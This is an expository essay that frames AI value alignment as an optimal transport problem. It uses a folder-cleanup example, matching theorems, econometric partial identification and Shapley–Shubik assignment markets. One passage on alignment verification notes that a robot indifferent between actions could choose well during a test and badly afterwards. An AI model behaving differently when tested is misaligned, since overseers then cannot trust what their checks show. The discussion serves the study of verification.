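# Matching human intentions to AI behaviour as an optimal transport problem

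## One instruction, many acceptable behaviours

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, or what they ought to want. In one approach, value learning, the system infers what people want from evidence such as their choices and ratings. Researchers usually do this by building a reward function, which *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a way to capture human preferences or goals in a score. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about how to move a quantity, such as bread from bakeries to shops, from one arrangement to another at the least total cost. Economists use it to study matching, for example which worker ends up at which firm.

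A system can usually carry out one instruction acceptably in many ways, and one behaviour can satisfy many different intentions. Optimal transport deals with pairings of that kind, so one could model value learning as a transport problem with human intentions on one side and AI behaviours on the other. This formulation is an inference that combines ideas from alignment research, economics and mathematics, and no established school stands behind it. Existing work under similar names addresses different problems. "Alignment via Optimal Transport", the training method in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024), compares the rewards of the responses people chose with the rewards of those they rejected, rather than pairing intentions with behaviours. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent an intention by a collection of specific requirements,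 but they ask whether success on the training requirements extends to new ones, which is a question about learning and doesn't need transport.

### Intention, instruction and behaviour

Suppose a person types "Clean up this folder" to an assistant with access to their files. Those words are the instruction. The intention is what the person wants, whether or not the words reveal it, and the behaviour is everything the assistant then does.

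People who type these words might want different things. Suppose 40% want the system to delete temporary files (T), 30% want it to sort the files into subfolders (S) and 30% want free disk space (D). The system's available behaviours are to sort the files (1), delete temporary files (2) or archive large old files (3). Someone with intention T accepts only behaviour 2, someone with S accepts only 1, and someone with D accepts 2 or 3, since either frees some space. The acceptance relation is the set of pairs in which the behaviour satisfies the intention, here (T, 2), (S, 1), (D, 2) and (D, 3). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate most of the difficulties.

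Intentions are one of six things with which an AI system might align, according to a 2020 classification by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists all six with the weakness of each. A system aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do, but nobody can spell out everything they care about, so it will probably pursue a proxy. A system aligned with intentions does what the person meant, which may be foolish or harmful. A system could instead follow the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, but people prefer some things that hurt them and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. It could also follow what the person would want if rational and informed, or what is objectively in their interest. Gabriel favours the sixth option, values, meaning roughly what people morally ought to do, though this leaves open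 which values to use and who selects them.

Philosophers dispute this ranking. Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, argue that Gabriel dismisses idealised preferences too quickly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as something people construct from their values, norms and reasons. On this view, a preference is evidence about those things but a poor target in itself. Much of the technical literature ignores these distinctions. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found researchers using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

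The acceptance relation is about intentions in roughly Gabriel's sense, so it is narrower than alignment. If the person wants the temporary files gone because they are evidence of a fraud, (T, 2) is still in the relation. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, count an assistant as misaligned when it disproportionately favours its user at the expense of society. A designer who models only acceptance has to add such limits separately, for instance by removing forbidden behaviours before matching.

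### Functions and relations

A function gives each input exactly one output, so a test with a single reference answer for each prompt treats the right behaviour as a function of the instruction. That is wrong for the folder example, where the same instruction has three behaviours that are each right for somebody. Using the intention as the input helps, but D still has two right answers. A relation allows this because it is a set of pairs, and any number of pairs may share an intention or a behaviour.

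The same problem arises when an observer tries to infer an intention from a behaviour. Somebody who is pleased with behaviour 2 may have had T or D in mind. Neuroscientists know this problem from research on how people understand each other's actions. In an example from *Learning to understand others' actions*, a person who raises a hand in the street could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and only the context makes one more likely. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* reports Jacob and Jeannerod's general argument that a mechanism that works from visual input alone cannot reliably infer the intention if two intentions would produce the same action.

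An ordinary reward function can represent the whole acceptance relation, including ties, if it takes the intention and the behaviour together and returns 1 for the four accepted pairs and 0 for the other five. Information is lost later, when a training procedure keeps one best answer per instruction or averages over people who wanted different things. The case for transport therefore has to rest on the fixed totals it adds for the intentions and the behaviours, not on many-to-many relations alone.

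### Four reasons for several right answers

The person may be indifferent. A request for a picture of a family at breakfast does not specify which wood the table should be, and many people who make it will not care. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and adds that the table probably matters more than the food if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. The person may therefore be happy to leave an unstated detail to the system, or may have forgotten to mention it. If they really are indifferent, any acceptable behaviour will do and a question wastes their time. The system can then choose on other grounds. For someone with D, for example, it could archive rather than delete, because archiving is easier to undo.

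Ambiguous instructions are different because the person has one intention but the words fit several, so a guess can fail completely. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and rewrote each one so that its goal, context or constraints became ambiguous or went missing. In one task, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. Across five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions and 25.0% with ambiguous goals. Some of that drop comes from the scoring. The evaluators always checked for the original task, so a sensible summary of some other kind counted as a failure, and an agent that asked a question got no reply. Still, a person who wanted the line count would have scored the runs in much the same way. The sensible responses are to ask,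 or to look for a behaviour that would satisfy several of the possible intentions. Language models often do neither. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes models that commit to a single interpretation and give confidently wrong answers.

Sometimes the observer lacks information that exists and would settle the matter. The person with the raised hand has a definite intention, and a passer-by who has noticed the wasp knows what it is. In the folder case, a warning an hour earlier that the disk was nearly full would point to D. The sensible response is to look before asking. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the point from the economics of delegation that even when two parties have identical incentives, a gap in information can lead one to act in a way the other does not want.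 But looking can take a lot of computation and still fail. When Huang and colleagues made the context unclear, agents used on average 66,600 more tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) than with full instructions, plausibly because they were comparing candidate sources, and they still succeeded far less often. Missing information is also hard to distinguish from ambiguity in practice, since words that confuse a stranger may be clear to a colleague who knows the person's habits.

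People may also disagree about what they want, and more information about the request can't resolve that. If a team shares the folder, and some members want it sorted while others want the old files taken out, a system that correctly identifies what each person wants may still have to disappoint someone. It then needs a fair way to decide or, where the task allows, a way to treat each person separately.

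Data on human preferences mix these cases together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of responses, and found clear splits over which response was better in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of the splits by cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

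| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Around a fifth of the splits thus involve ambiguity that a question to the user might have resolved. Many more reflect differences in taste. Standard practice is to take a majority vote and treat dissent as noise. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one response about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random variation among annotators from systematic variation, which a model can learn. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the common training method of reinforcement learning from human feedback also treats a deep moral commitment and a passing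 preference as the same kind of signal.

This matters for the transport model because its inputs do not record which case applies. The weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 could describe one observer's uncertainty about one person, the mix of intentions among everybody who types the instruction, or the factions in a team. The right response differs among these cases even though the arithmetic is the same. In the folder example, the weights describe the mix of people who type the instruction, and only the people with D are indifferent.

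### Distributions, couplings and costs

A distribution divides a total of one into shares, like the 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 above. Transport needs a distribution on the other side as well. Suppose that over many such requests the system sorts in 30% of cases, deletes temporary files in 50% and archives in 20%. A coupling is a table that shows how often each intention meets each behaviour while respecting both sets of totals. The totals are the marginals of the coupling, and they sit in the margins of the table:

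| Intention | 1: sort | 2: delete temporary files | 3: archive large old files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: delete temporary files | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| S: sort into subfolders | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D: free disk space | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) takes an example from the mathematician Cédric Villani that uses bread in place of behaviours. Here the two sets of totals mean that every loaf comes from some bakery and that some shop sells it.

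Each pair has a cost, a number that measures how badly the behaviour serves the intention. The crudest choice is 0 for an accepted pair and 1 for any other. The cost of a coupling is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the cost of its pair. The coupling above has cost 0 because all its weight lies on accepted pairs.

Other couplings with the same totals do worse. A system given only the words "Clean up this folder" cannot treat T, S and D differently, so it sorts, deletes and archives in the proportions 30:50:20 within every row. The accepted pairs then carry 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for T, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for S and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for D. These add up to 0.5, so half the people get something they did not want. The system would need information about each person's intention to reach the zero-cost table.

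### Monge's problem and Kantorovich's

The French engineer and mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in 1781. He wanted to move soil from excavations to places that needed filling, over the least distance, and he assigned each particle of soil to one destination. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An Econometrician's Guide to Optimal Transport*, call such a coupling deterministic because the source determines the destination. Applied to the folder, Monge's version requires the same behaviour for everybody with T, and likewise for S and D.

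No such rule exists for the totals in the table, because it would have to move blocks of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 whole, and no combination of those blocks adds up to 0.5. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a single source must send half its mass to each of two destinations.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle in 1942 by allowing a source to split its mass among several destinations. By Galichon and Henry's account he noticed the link to Monge only in 1948. Write *p<sub>x</sub>* for the share of intention *x*, *q<sub>y</sub>* for the share of behaviour *y*, *c<sub>xy</sub>* for the cost of the pair and π<sub>*xy*</sub> for the weight that the coupling gives it. Kantorovich's program is then

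$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{x,y} c_{xy}\,\pi_{xy} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi_{xy} = p_x \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \sum_x \pi_{xy} = q_y \ \text{ for every } y.$$

Monge's problem adds the condition that each row of the table has a single non-zero entry. Without it, the problem is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve. Economists often maximise surplus, which is cost with the sign reversed, and attach prices to the two sets of totals. Adding an entropy term, which favours spread-out tables, gives softer assignments.

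Splitting the people with D into 0.1 and 0.2 can mean that the system chooses at random for each person, or that some of them get one behaviour and the rest get another. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, compare Kantorovich's step to allowing mixed strategies in game theory, where a player chooses at random, but they warn that the analogy has limits because a plan can also describe a population whose members receive different things. For example, suppose there are ten requests, four with T, three with S and three with D, and the system sorts three times, deletes five times and archives twice. One of the three people with D gets deletion and the other two get archiving, so nobody gets a fraction of a behaviour and nothing is random. In general, if all the totals are whole numbers, some optimal plan consists of whole assignments. This doesn't help with a single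 request from a single person, because the system will do one thing to that folder and the person had one thing in mind.

A many-to-many acceptance relation does not force any splitting either. If the system sorted in 30% of cases, deleted in 70% and never archived, Monge's version would work, sending S to behaviour 1 and both T and D to behaviour 2, again at zero cost. The split in the table came from requiring the system to archive in 20% of cases. Such a requirement makes sense for bread, because a shop has room for only so many loaves. But an assistant has no comparable limit on deletions, and it is far from obvious what should fix the total for each behaviour.

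## Specifying a set of acceptable behaviours

The totals for each behaviour can come from a log rather than being imposed. Suppose an auditor knows from an assistant's records how often it sorted, deleted and archived, and knows from a survey what people who type "Clean up this folder" tend to want. Neither source links a person to what the assistant did for them, but the auditor can still check whether the two sets of totals are compatible with everyone having got something acceptable. If they aren't, the assistant must have failed some people, though the auditor can't identify them.

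Γ denotes the acceptance relation, and Γ(*A*) denotes the set of behaviours that are acceptable under at least one intention in a group *A*. Γ always refers to the allowed pairs here, although Galichon and Henry use it for the forbidden pairs when they state the general theorem and for the allowed pairs when they apply it. If pairs in Γ have cost 0 and all others have cost 1, the cost of a coupling is the share of requests that end in an unacceptable behaviour, and Kantorovich's program finds the smallest such share possible given the totals.

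### A test on groups of intentions

Half of the test is easy to see. If everybody in group *A* gets something acceptable, all of their mass lands on behaviours in Γ(*A*), so the system must perform those behaviours at least that often. A group with more mass than its acceptable behaviours is therefore proof of failure, and the excess is a lower bound on how many people the system failed. The harder half is the converse. If no group has an excess, some coupling uses only acceptable pairs. In general,

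$$\min_{\pi}\ \pi(\text{unacceptable pairs}) \;=\; \max_{A}\ \bigl[\,p(A) - q(\Gamma(A))\,\bigr],$$

where *p*(*A*) is the total share of the intentions in *A* and *q*(Γ(*A*)) is the total share of the behaviours acceptable to some member. The empty group counts too, so the maximum is never below zero.

The proof gives each intention a number φ<sub>*x*</sub> and each behaviour a number ψ<sub>*y*</sub>, which economists call prices, such that φ<sub>*x*</sub> + ψ<sub>*y*</sub> never exceeds the cost of the pair. The sum of these numbers, weighted by the shares, cannot exceed the cost of any coupling, and by the duality theorem for linear programs its largest value equals the lowest cost. When all costs are 0 or 1, some choice that reaches this maximum has every φ between 0 and 1 and every ψ between −1 and 0. Each cut-off *t* between 0 and 1 then defines a group *A* of intentions with φ<sub>*x*</sub>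 ≥ *t* and a set *B* of behaviours with −ψ<sub>*y*</sub> ≥ *t*. An acceptable pair has cost 0, so φ<sub>*x*</sub> ≤ −ψ<sub>*y*</sub>, and *B* therefore contains every behaviour acceptable for some intention in *A*. The average of *p*(*A*) − *q*(*B*) over all cut-offs equals the weighted sum, so at least one cut-off gives a group for which *p*(*A*) − *q*(*B*) is at least that sum.

We apply the test to two logs. In the first, the assistant's shares of sorting, deleting and archiving are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In the second, they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

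| Group of intentions | Share of requests | Acceptable behaviours | Their share, first log | Their share, second log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | **0.3** |
| S | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T, S | 0.7 | 1, 2 | 0.8 | **0.6** |
| T, D | 0.7 | 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| S, D | 0.6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| T, S, D | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first log passes because the zero-cost coupling in the earlier table has the same totals. The second log fails on T by 0.1, because 40% of people accept only deletion and the assistant deleted in only 30% of cases. T and S together also fail by 0.1, so at least 0.1 of the mass must be unacceptable. The assistant can attain this bound by archiving for a quarter of the people with T and everybody with D, and giving everybody else what they wanted.

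Mathematicians have proved versions of this result in several settings. Philip Hall proved in his 1935 marriage theorem, which deals with whole objects, that everyone in a finite group can have a different acceptable partner exactly when every subgroup of *k* people has at least *k* acceptable partners between them. With ten requests and ten actions, this is the folder test. Volker Strassen's work in the 1960s covers probability distributions. Zvi Artstein's 1983 version starts from random sets. Here, a person drawn at random has the set of acceptable behaviours {2}, {1} or {2, 3}. Artstein's theorem describes every distribution that can result from picking one element from each set. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, write his condition in an equivalent form, which requires the probability of each set of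 behaviours to be at least the share of people who accept nothing outside it. For the folder, this means that the assistant can please everybody only if it sorts in exactly 30% of cases and deletes in at least 40%.

The number of groups doubles with each extra intention, so checking them all is impractical for a realistic list. The same problem arises in models of competition. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) counts 256 inequalities for a game in which three firms decide whether to enter a market, and only two of them hold automatically. Many of the rest are usually redundant. In the folder example, only the rows for T, for S, and for T with D are needed. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) uses the term "core-determining" for a smaller collection of inequalities that implies all the others. Kaido and Molinari report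 an algorithm that finds such a collection in seconds for entry games with 10<sup>14</sup> inequalities. One can also solve the transport problem directly, without listing the groups.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A pass shows that some assignment with these totals would have served everybody, but the assistant may have used a different one. With the totals of the first log, an assistant that ignored intentions would serve only half the people. An assistant could serve even fewer by sorting for everybody with D, deleting for everybody with S and archiving for half of those with T, which would satisfy only the other half of T. The same theorem, with allowed and forbidden pairs exchanged, shows that this is the worst case. The totals are therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 100% of people getting what they wanted, and only records that link intentions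 to behaviours can narrow the range.

### Models that predict a set of outcomes

Economists use the same inequalities to learn about things they can't observe. *Finite-Sample Inference in Partially Identified and Incomplete Models* (Li and Henry, 2022) includes a standard example in which two firms decide whether to serve a market. The profit each firm would earn alone is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the economist doesn't observe it. If both firms enter, each one's profit falls by θ. When both firms' solo profits are between 0 and θ, either could make money alone, but both would lose money if they both entered. The theory then predicts that one firm will enter, but not which one.

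Economists call such a model incomplete because it predicts a set of outcomes rather than a single one. If θ is 1, for example, neither firm enters in 25% of markets, both enter in 2.5%, and in 11.7% the model allows either firm to be the only entrant. The first firm could therefore be the only entrant in anywhere from 30.4% to 42.1% of markets.

The firms' unobserved profits correspond to the intentions, the observed entries correspond to the behaviours, and the relation Γ(θ) depends on a parameter θ that the economist wants to know. Galichon and Henry pointed out in 2006, and again with Ivar Ekeland in 2010, that a value of θ is compatible with the data exactly when the transport problem has cost zero. The identified set consists of all such values. Ekeland, Galichon and Henry also covered the case where the researcher knows only some averages of the hidden variable rather than its distribution,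 which would help an auditor with a poor survey.

One could complete the model by assuming a rule for choosing between the two firms, such as a coin toss. *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* objects that researchers usually have no reason to believe any particular rule, and Kaido and Molinari add that different plausible rules can lead to notably different conclusions about competition. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes this problem from missing data, because missing values exist even though the dataset lacks them, whereas a theory that permits two outcomes contains no further fact about which one should occur. A person whose intention is unknown differs in the same way from one who is indifferent.

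This ambiguity limits what an observer can infer about a population. Suppose the auditor has the first log and knows that everybody was happy, but has no survey. Only people with S accept sorting, so their share must be 0.3. The share of people with T can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and people with D make up the rest. The identified set for T includes the true share of 0.4, but it also includes 0, which would mean that nobody specifically wanted the temporary files gone. Incompleteness doesn't always have this effect, and Li and Henry distinguish it from partial identification. In their entry game, for example, the share of markets with both firms depends on θ alone, so it determines θ exactly even though the model is incomplete.

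The analysis so far treats the observed shares as exact. With only ten requests, a log that shows four sorted folders where three people wanted sorting might only reflect who happened to write in that day. Li and Henry's test accounts for this sampling variation. For a candidate value of θ, they simulate many samples of the hidden variable and, in each one, choose the permitted outcomes that maximise the transport cost. They reject the value only if the transport cost for the real data exceeds, say, 95% of these worst-case costs. The test therefore wrongly rejects a true value at most 5% of the time, at any sample size and under any rule for choosing among permitted outcomes.

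The last guarantee matters because the choices may be related. Li and Henry simulated consumers who each consider two of three products and buy the one they like better, so nobody buys their least favourite. A platform then promotes whichever product it can get the most people to buy, and shows it to each of them next to the product they like least. Every purchase satisfies the acceptance relation. But in every sample the promoted product takes at least two thirds of sales, and two thirds is the highest average share the theory allows. A conventional test that treats purchases as independent rejected the true parameter in about 14% to 16% of simulated datasets with 100 or more consumers, instead of the intended 5%. Li and Henry's own test rejected it in 4.2% to 5.6%.

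An audit of an AI system could easily run into this, because one model handles all the requests and is likely to break ties the same way each time. An update might also switch everybody with D from archiving to deletion at once. Ten thousand logged requests would then provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent ones.

### Relations that are too loose or too strict

Adding pairs to Γ can never make the test harder to pass, because every Γ(*A*) stays the same or grows. If the auditor decides that people with T would accept archiving, the second log passes even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed. A relation that accepts every pair cannot be violated, and it is useless for learning because any population is then compatible with any log. An instruction to "handle the folder sensibly" comes close to such a relation if nobody says what would not be sensible.

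A relation that is too strict can instead lead to a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the auditor wrongly believes that people with D accept only archiving. Given the first log and the knowledge that everybody was happy, the auditor would conclude that the shares of T, S and D are exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which fall within the wide range given by the correct relation.

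Kaido and Molinari describe this as a general hazard of misspecified models, which don't fit the real process at any parameter value. The identified set may be empty, or it may be spuriously small, which a researcher may take as a sign of informative data. In one of their entry games, the effect of competition depends on a yes-or-no characteristic of the market. A whole curve of parameter values fits the data when this characteristic is recorded correctly, but no value fits if it is recorded wrongly in any fraction of cases, however small. The same happens with the folder, where a log that shows 31% sorting instead of the true 30% rules out every acceptable coupling.

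They fix this by keeping the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, and minimise it over the parameters and over all the predictions the model permits at each parameter value. The resulting set is never empty, and in the entry game it keeps the shape of the original curve. A cruder fix for the folder example is to use the transport cost. The log with 31% sorting has a minimum cost of 0.01, which an auditor could reasonably attribute to noise.

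The auditor cannot use either repair to confirm that the relation was right. Kaido and Molinari accept this, arguing that all models are approximations and that researchers often estimate the best-fitting parameters in practice anyway. That seems a fair defence when the aim is to describe airlines. It is less reassuring when the relation determines what an assistant may do to somebody's files, because the best fit under a wrong relation may still permit actions that people would hate.

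### When every optimal policy has to be acceptable

A designer can also give a relation to a system as a permission, and then the two kinds of error have different consequences. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, work out a criterion for this case with reward functions. They consider a robot that maximises a reward *R*′ while the human's reward is *R*. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and OPT(*R*) is the set of all policies that are optimal for *R*. The robot counts as exactly aligned if

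$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R),$$

that is, if everything the robot might regard as best is also best for the human.

The direction of the inclusion matters. If the robot's reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the one the human wants. A check that the human's favourite policy is among the robot's optima would therefore succeed, even though the robot could do anything. The opposite mismatch is harmless. Someone with D is equally happy with deletion and archiving, so a robot that always archives still gives them something they want.

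The same reasoning applies to a written specification, though this step goes beyond what Brown and colleagues prove. For each intention, the specification should permit at least one behaviour, and every behaviour it permits should be acceptable. A specification that is too strict loses some flexibility, while one that is too loose allows failures. Strictness is a greater problem for inference, where it misled the auditor about the shares, so it would be a mistake to use the same relation for both purposes without checking. For example, "Only archive for people who want space" may be a good rule for the assistant, but it may be wrong to infer from archiving that a person wants space.

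Inclusion is also a stronger requirement than the test on totals. If it holds for every intention, and the system knows which intention it faces, everyone gets an acceptable behaviour whatever the behaviour shares turn out to be. Inclusion seems the more natural standard when there is no limit on how often an assistant can perform each behaviour. An outsider who sees only totals is left with the group inequalities.

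The drawback is that inclusion is hard to check from outside. Brown and colleagues want something like a driving test, a short set of questions that any robot must answer correctly. They show that such a test can establish exact alignment if the robot is rational, its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's, and the tester can ask about its rewards or its preferences between courses of action. If the tester can ask only what the robot would do, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that is indifferent between actions could choose well during the test and badly afterwards. They also define approximate alignment, which allows a policy to fall short of the best achievable value by at most ε from any starting state. Someone has to choose ε, and a larger value gives a looser acceptance relation.

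### Who decides what is acceptable

The mathematics does not determine which pairs belong in Γ. The simplest rule is to include a pair if the behaviour would satisfy the person, which one can learn by asking people or watching what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for using the norms of the system's role instead. On this view, an assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and stakeholders should negotiate and agree on what that is.

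Part of the paper's argument is that preferences are not a stable target, because they change and conflict from one context to the next. Asking what someone would want if better informed helps when they are only learning about themselves, but not when their values have changed. The paper also argues that common training methods already depend on norms. The raters who compare a model's responses are usually not its users. They judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about those standards more than about what the raters want for themselves. If that is right, a majority vote among raters has no special authority. For example, if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will probably do harm, and it may be better to give more weight to the people it would harm.

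The phrase "a good assistant" is vague. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the person values, leaves hard choices to them and might refuse to harm others directly. But the paper leaves the definitive answer to society, and people may disagree about norms as stubbornly as about anything else. Norms can also be paternalistic. A rule that good assistants never delete files without a backup would frustrate someone who knows what they are doing. A defender of norms could reply that satisfying preferences also requires a normative decision about whose preferences count and when.

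In the folder example, the two sources produce different relations. Suppose that one request in a hundred comes from the person who wants to destroy evidence of a fraud. A relation built from preferences allows the deletion. A relation built from the role would presumably forbid it, and since this person accepts nothing else, no acceptable behaviour would remain. The group test then fails by 0.01 whatever the assistant does. The designer has to add refusal to the list of behaviours and mark it as acceptable for this intention, although the person would be furious. Neither relation contains the other, so the role-based one is not simply a stricter version of the preference-based one.

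The positions are closer than this suggests, because *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* grants that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, though it treats this as separate from learning how to assist them. In terms of couplings, what the person wants determines which row of the table they are in, and the norms determine which entries in that row are allowed. This division seems sensible, but it doesn't make the norms any easier to choose, and the choice changes the result of an audit. An auditor who fills in Γ from satisfaction surveys will count a refusal to destroy the evidence as a failure, while one who fills it in from the norms of the role will count deleting the evidence as a failure.

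## Matching markets and the question of scarcity

A yes-or-no relation treats all acceptable behaviours as equally good. Someone who wants free disk space may accept both deletion and archiving but prefer archiving, because they can get the files back. A surplus records such differences by giving each pair a number Φ<sub>*xy*</sub> for how well behaviour *y* serves intention *x*. The acceptance relation is the special case where the number is 1 for accepted pairs and 0 for all others. The aim is then to find the coupling with the highest total surplus, given the shares of intentions and behaviours.

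Economists use the same problem to describe markets in which workers look for firms or buyers look for houses. Their central result is that, under certain assumptions, people trading freely could settle on the assignment with the highest total surplus. The mathematics applies unchanged to intentions and behaviours, but the economic interpretation may not, because a house can have only one buyer while an assistant can archive files for everybody.

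### The dual problem

The prices φ and ψ in the test on groups of intentions solve a second problem, called the dual of Kantorovich's program. Their signs reverse when the aim is to maximise surplus. With *u<sub>x</sub>* for the price of intention *x* and *v<sub>y</sub>* for the price of behaviour *y*, the dual is

$$\min_{u,v}\ \sum_x p_x u_x + \sum_y q_y v_y \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_x + v_y \ge \Phi_{xy} \ \text{ for every pair.}$$

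For the cost version, Galichon and Henry interpret the prices as charges for loading goods at the origin and unloading them at the destination. Together, these charges cannot exceed the cost of the trip. In a labour market, *u<sub>x</sub>* is what a worker of type *x* earns and *v<sub>y</sub>* is the profit of a firm of type *y*.

Any numbers that satisfy the constraint put a ceiling on the total surplus, and by the duality theorem the lowest ceiling equals the highest surplus. To see where the ceiling comes from, multiply each inequality by the weight π<sub>*xy*</sub> that a coupling gives to the pair, and add them all up. The right-hand side becomes the surplus of the coupling and the left-hand side becomes the dual objective. The two sides can be equal only if no pair with positive weight has any slack, so at the optimum

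$$\pi_{xy} > 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ u_x + v_y = \Phi_{xy}.$$

This condition is called complementary slackness. Conversely, if a coupling and a set of prices satisfy it, both are optimal. Anyone can therefore check a proposed solution without searching through the alternatives.

### Two requests and one reviewer

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, gives a case with two men and two women that is small enough to solve by hand. His numbers also fit a problem that an AI company might have. Suppose Ana and Ben have each asked an assistant to reorganise an archive, and a human reviewer has time to check only one of the results before the assistant makes the changes. The surpluses are:

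| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 7 |

Giving the review to Ana produces 8 + 7 = 15, and giving it to Ben produces 4 + 9 = 13. Ana should get it because a review adds 4 to her result and only 2 to Ben's, even though the largest number in the table is Ben's.

The prices follow from complementary slackness. Write *v<sub>R</sub>* for the price of a reviewed result and *v<sub>N</sub>* for the price of an unreviewed one. The two pairs in use give *u*<sub>Ana</sub> = 8 − *v<sub>R</sub>* and *u*<sub>Ben</sub> = 7 − *v<sub>N</sub>*. For the two unused pairs, the constraints are *u*<sub>Ana</sub> + *v<sub>N</sub>* ≥ 4 and *u*<sub>Ben</sub> + *v<sub>R</sub>* ≥ 9. Substituting gives

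$$2 \ \le\ v_R - v_N \ \le\ 4.$$

The extra price of a review thus lies between its worth to Ben and its worth to Ana. At an extra price of 3, for example, Ana would buy it and Ben wouldn't. Only the difference between the two prices matters, since adding a constant to both *v*s and subtracting it from both *u*s leaves every sum of a *u* and a *v* the same.

In Becker's version, the first couple splits its 8 into 3 for the man and 5 for the woman, and the second couple splits its 7 into 5 and 2. The second man and the first woman could produce 9 together, but they already receive 5 each, so no split of 9 could make both of them better off.

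### Why free trade reaches the planner's assignment

Shapley and Shubik (1971) give the general result in *The Assignment Game I*. In their housing market, every owner has one house to sell and every buyer wants one. An outcome is in the core if no group of people could do better by leaving and trading among themselves. A group does best by splitting into buyer–seller pairs and sharing the proceeds, so it is enough to check pairs. A pair can do better on its own only if *u<sub>x</sub>* + *v<sub>y</sub>* is less than Φ<sub>*xy*</sub>, which the dual constraint rules out. The payoffs in a core outcome also add up to the surplus from the actual trades, so by the ceiling argument, no other assignment could produce more. Conversely, any solution of the dual divides the highest surplus in a way that no pair can improve on. The core and the set of dual solutions are therefore the same.

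One of their examples has three houses, with values in dollars:

| House | Owner's value | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 | A possible price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 23,000 | 26,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 21,000 | 20,500 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 21,000 | 22,000 | 17,000 | 19,000 |

At these prices, buyer 1 would gain $1,000 from house 1, $1,500 from house 2 and $2,000 from house 3, and so chooses house 3. By the same comparison, buyer 2 chooses house 1 and buyer 3 chooses house 2. Each buyer wants a different house, and the total gain of $16,000 is the highest possible. Other prices work too. The lowest are $21,000, $20,000 and $19,000, and the highest are $23,000, $21,000 and $20,000, which would give the sellers $4,000 more in total.

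We can conclude little about fairness from this result. Fahli and Galichon point out that payments cancel when everybody's gains are added up, so the market maximises the unweighted sum of gains, however those gains are divided. Shapley and Shubik also acknowledge that the core does not account for some sources of bargaining power, such as the sellers' ability to block every trade by acting together.

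### Which assumptions carry over

Shapley and Shubik assume that people value outcomes in money, that they can pay each other, that the goods are indivisible, and that each seller has exactly one unit while each buyer wants exactly one. Indivisibility carries over easily, because the assistant does one thing in response to a request. The assumptions about money are more doubtful, and the assumption that each seller has one unit usually fails.

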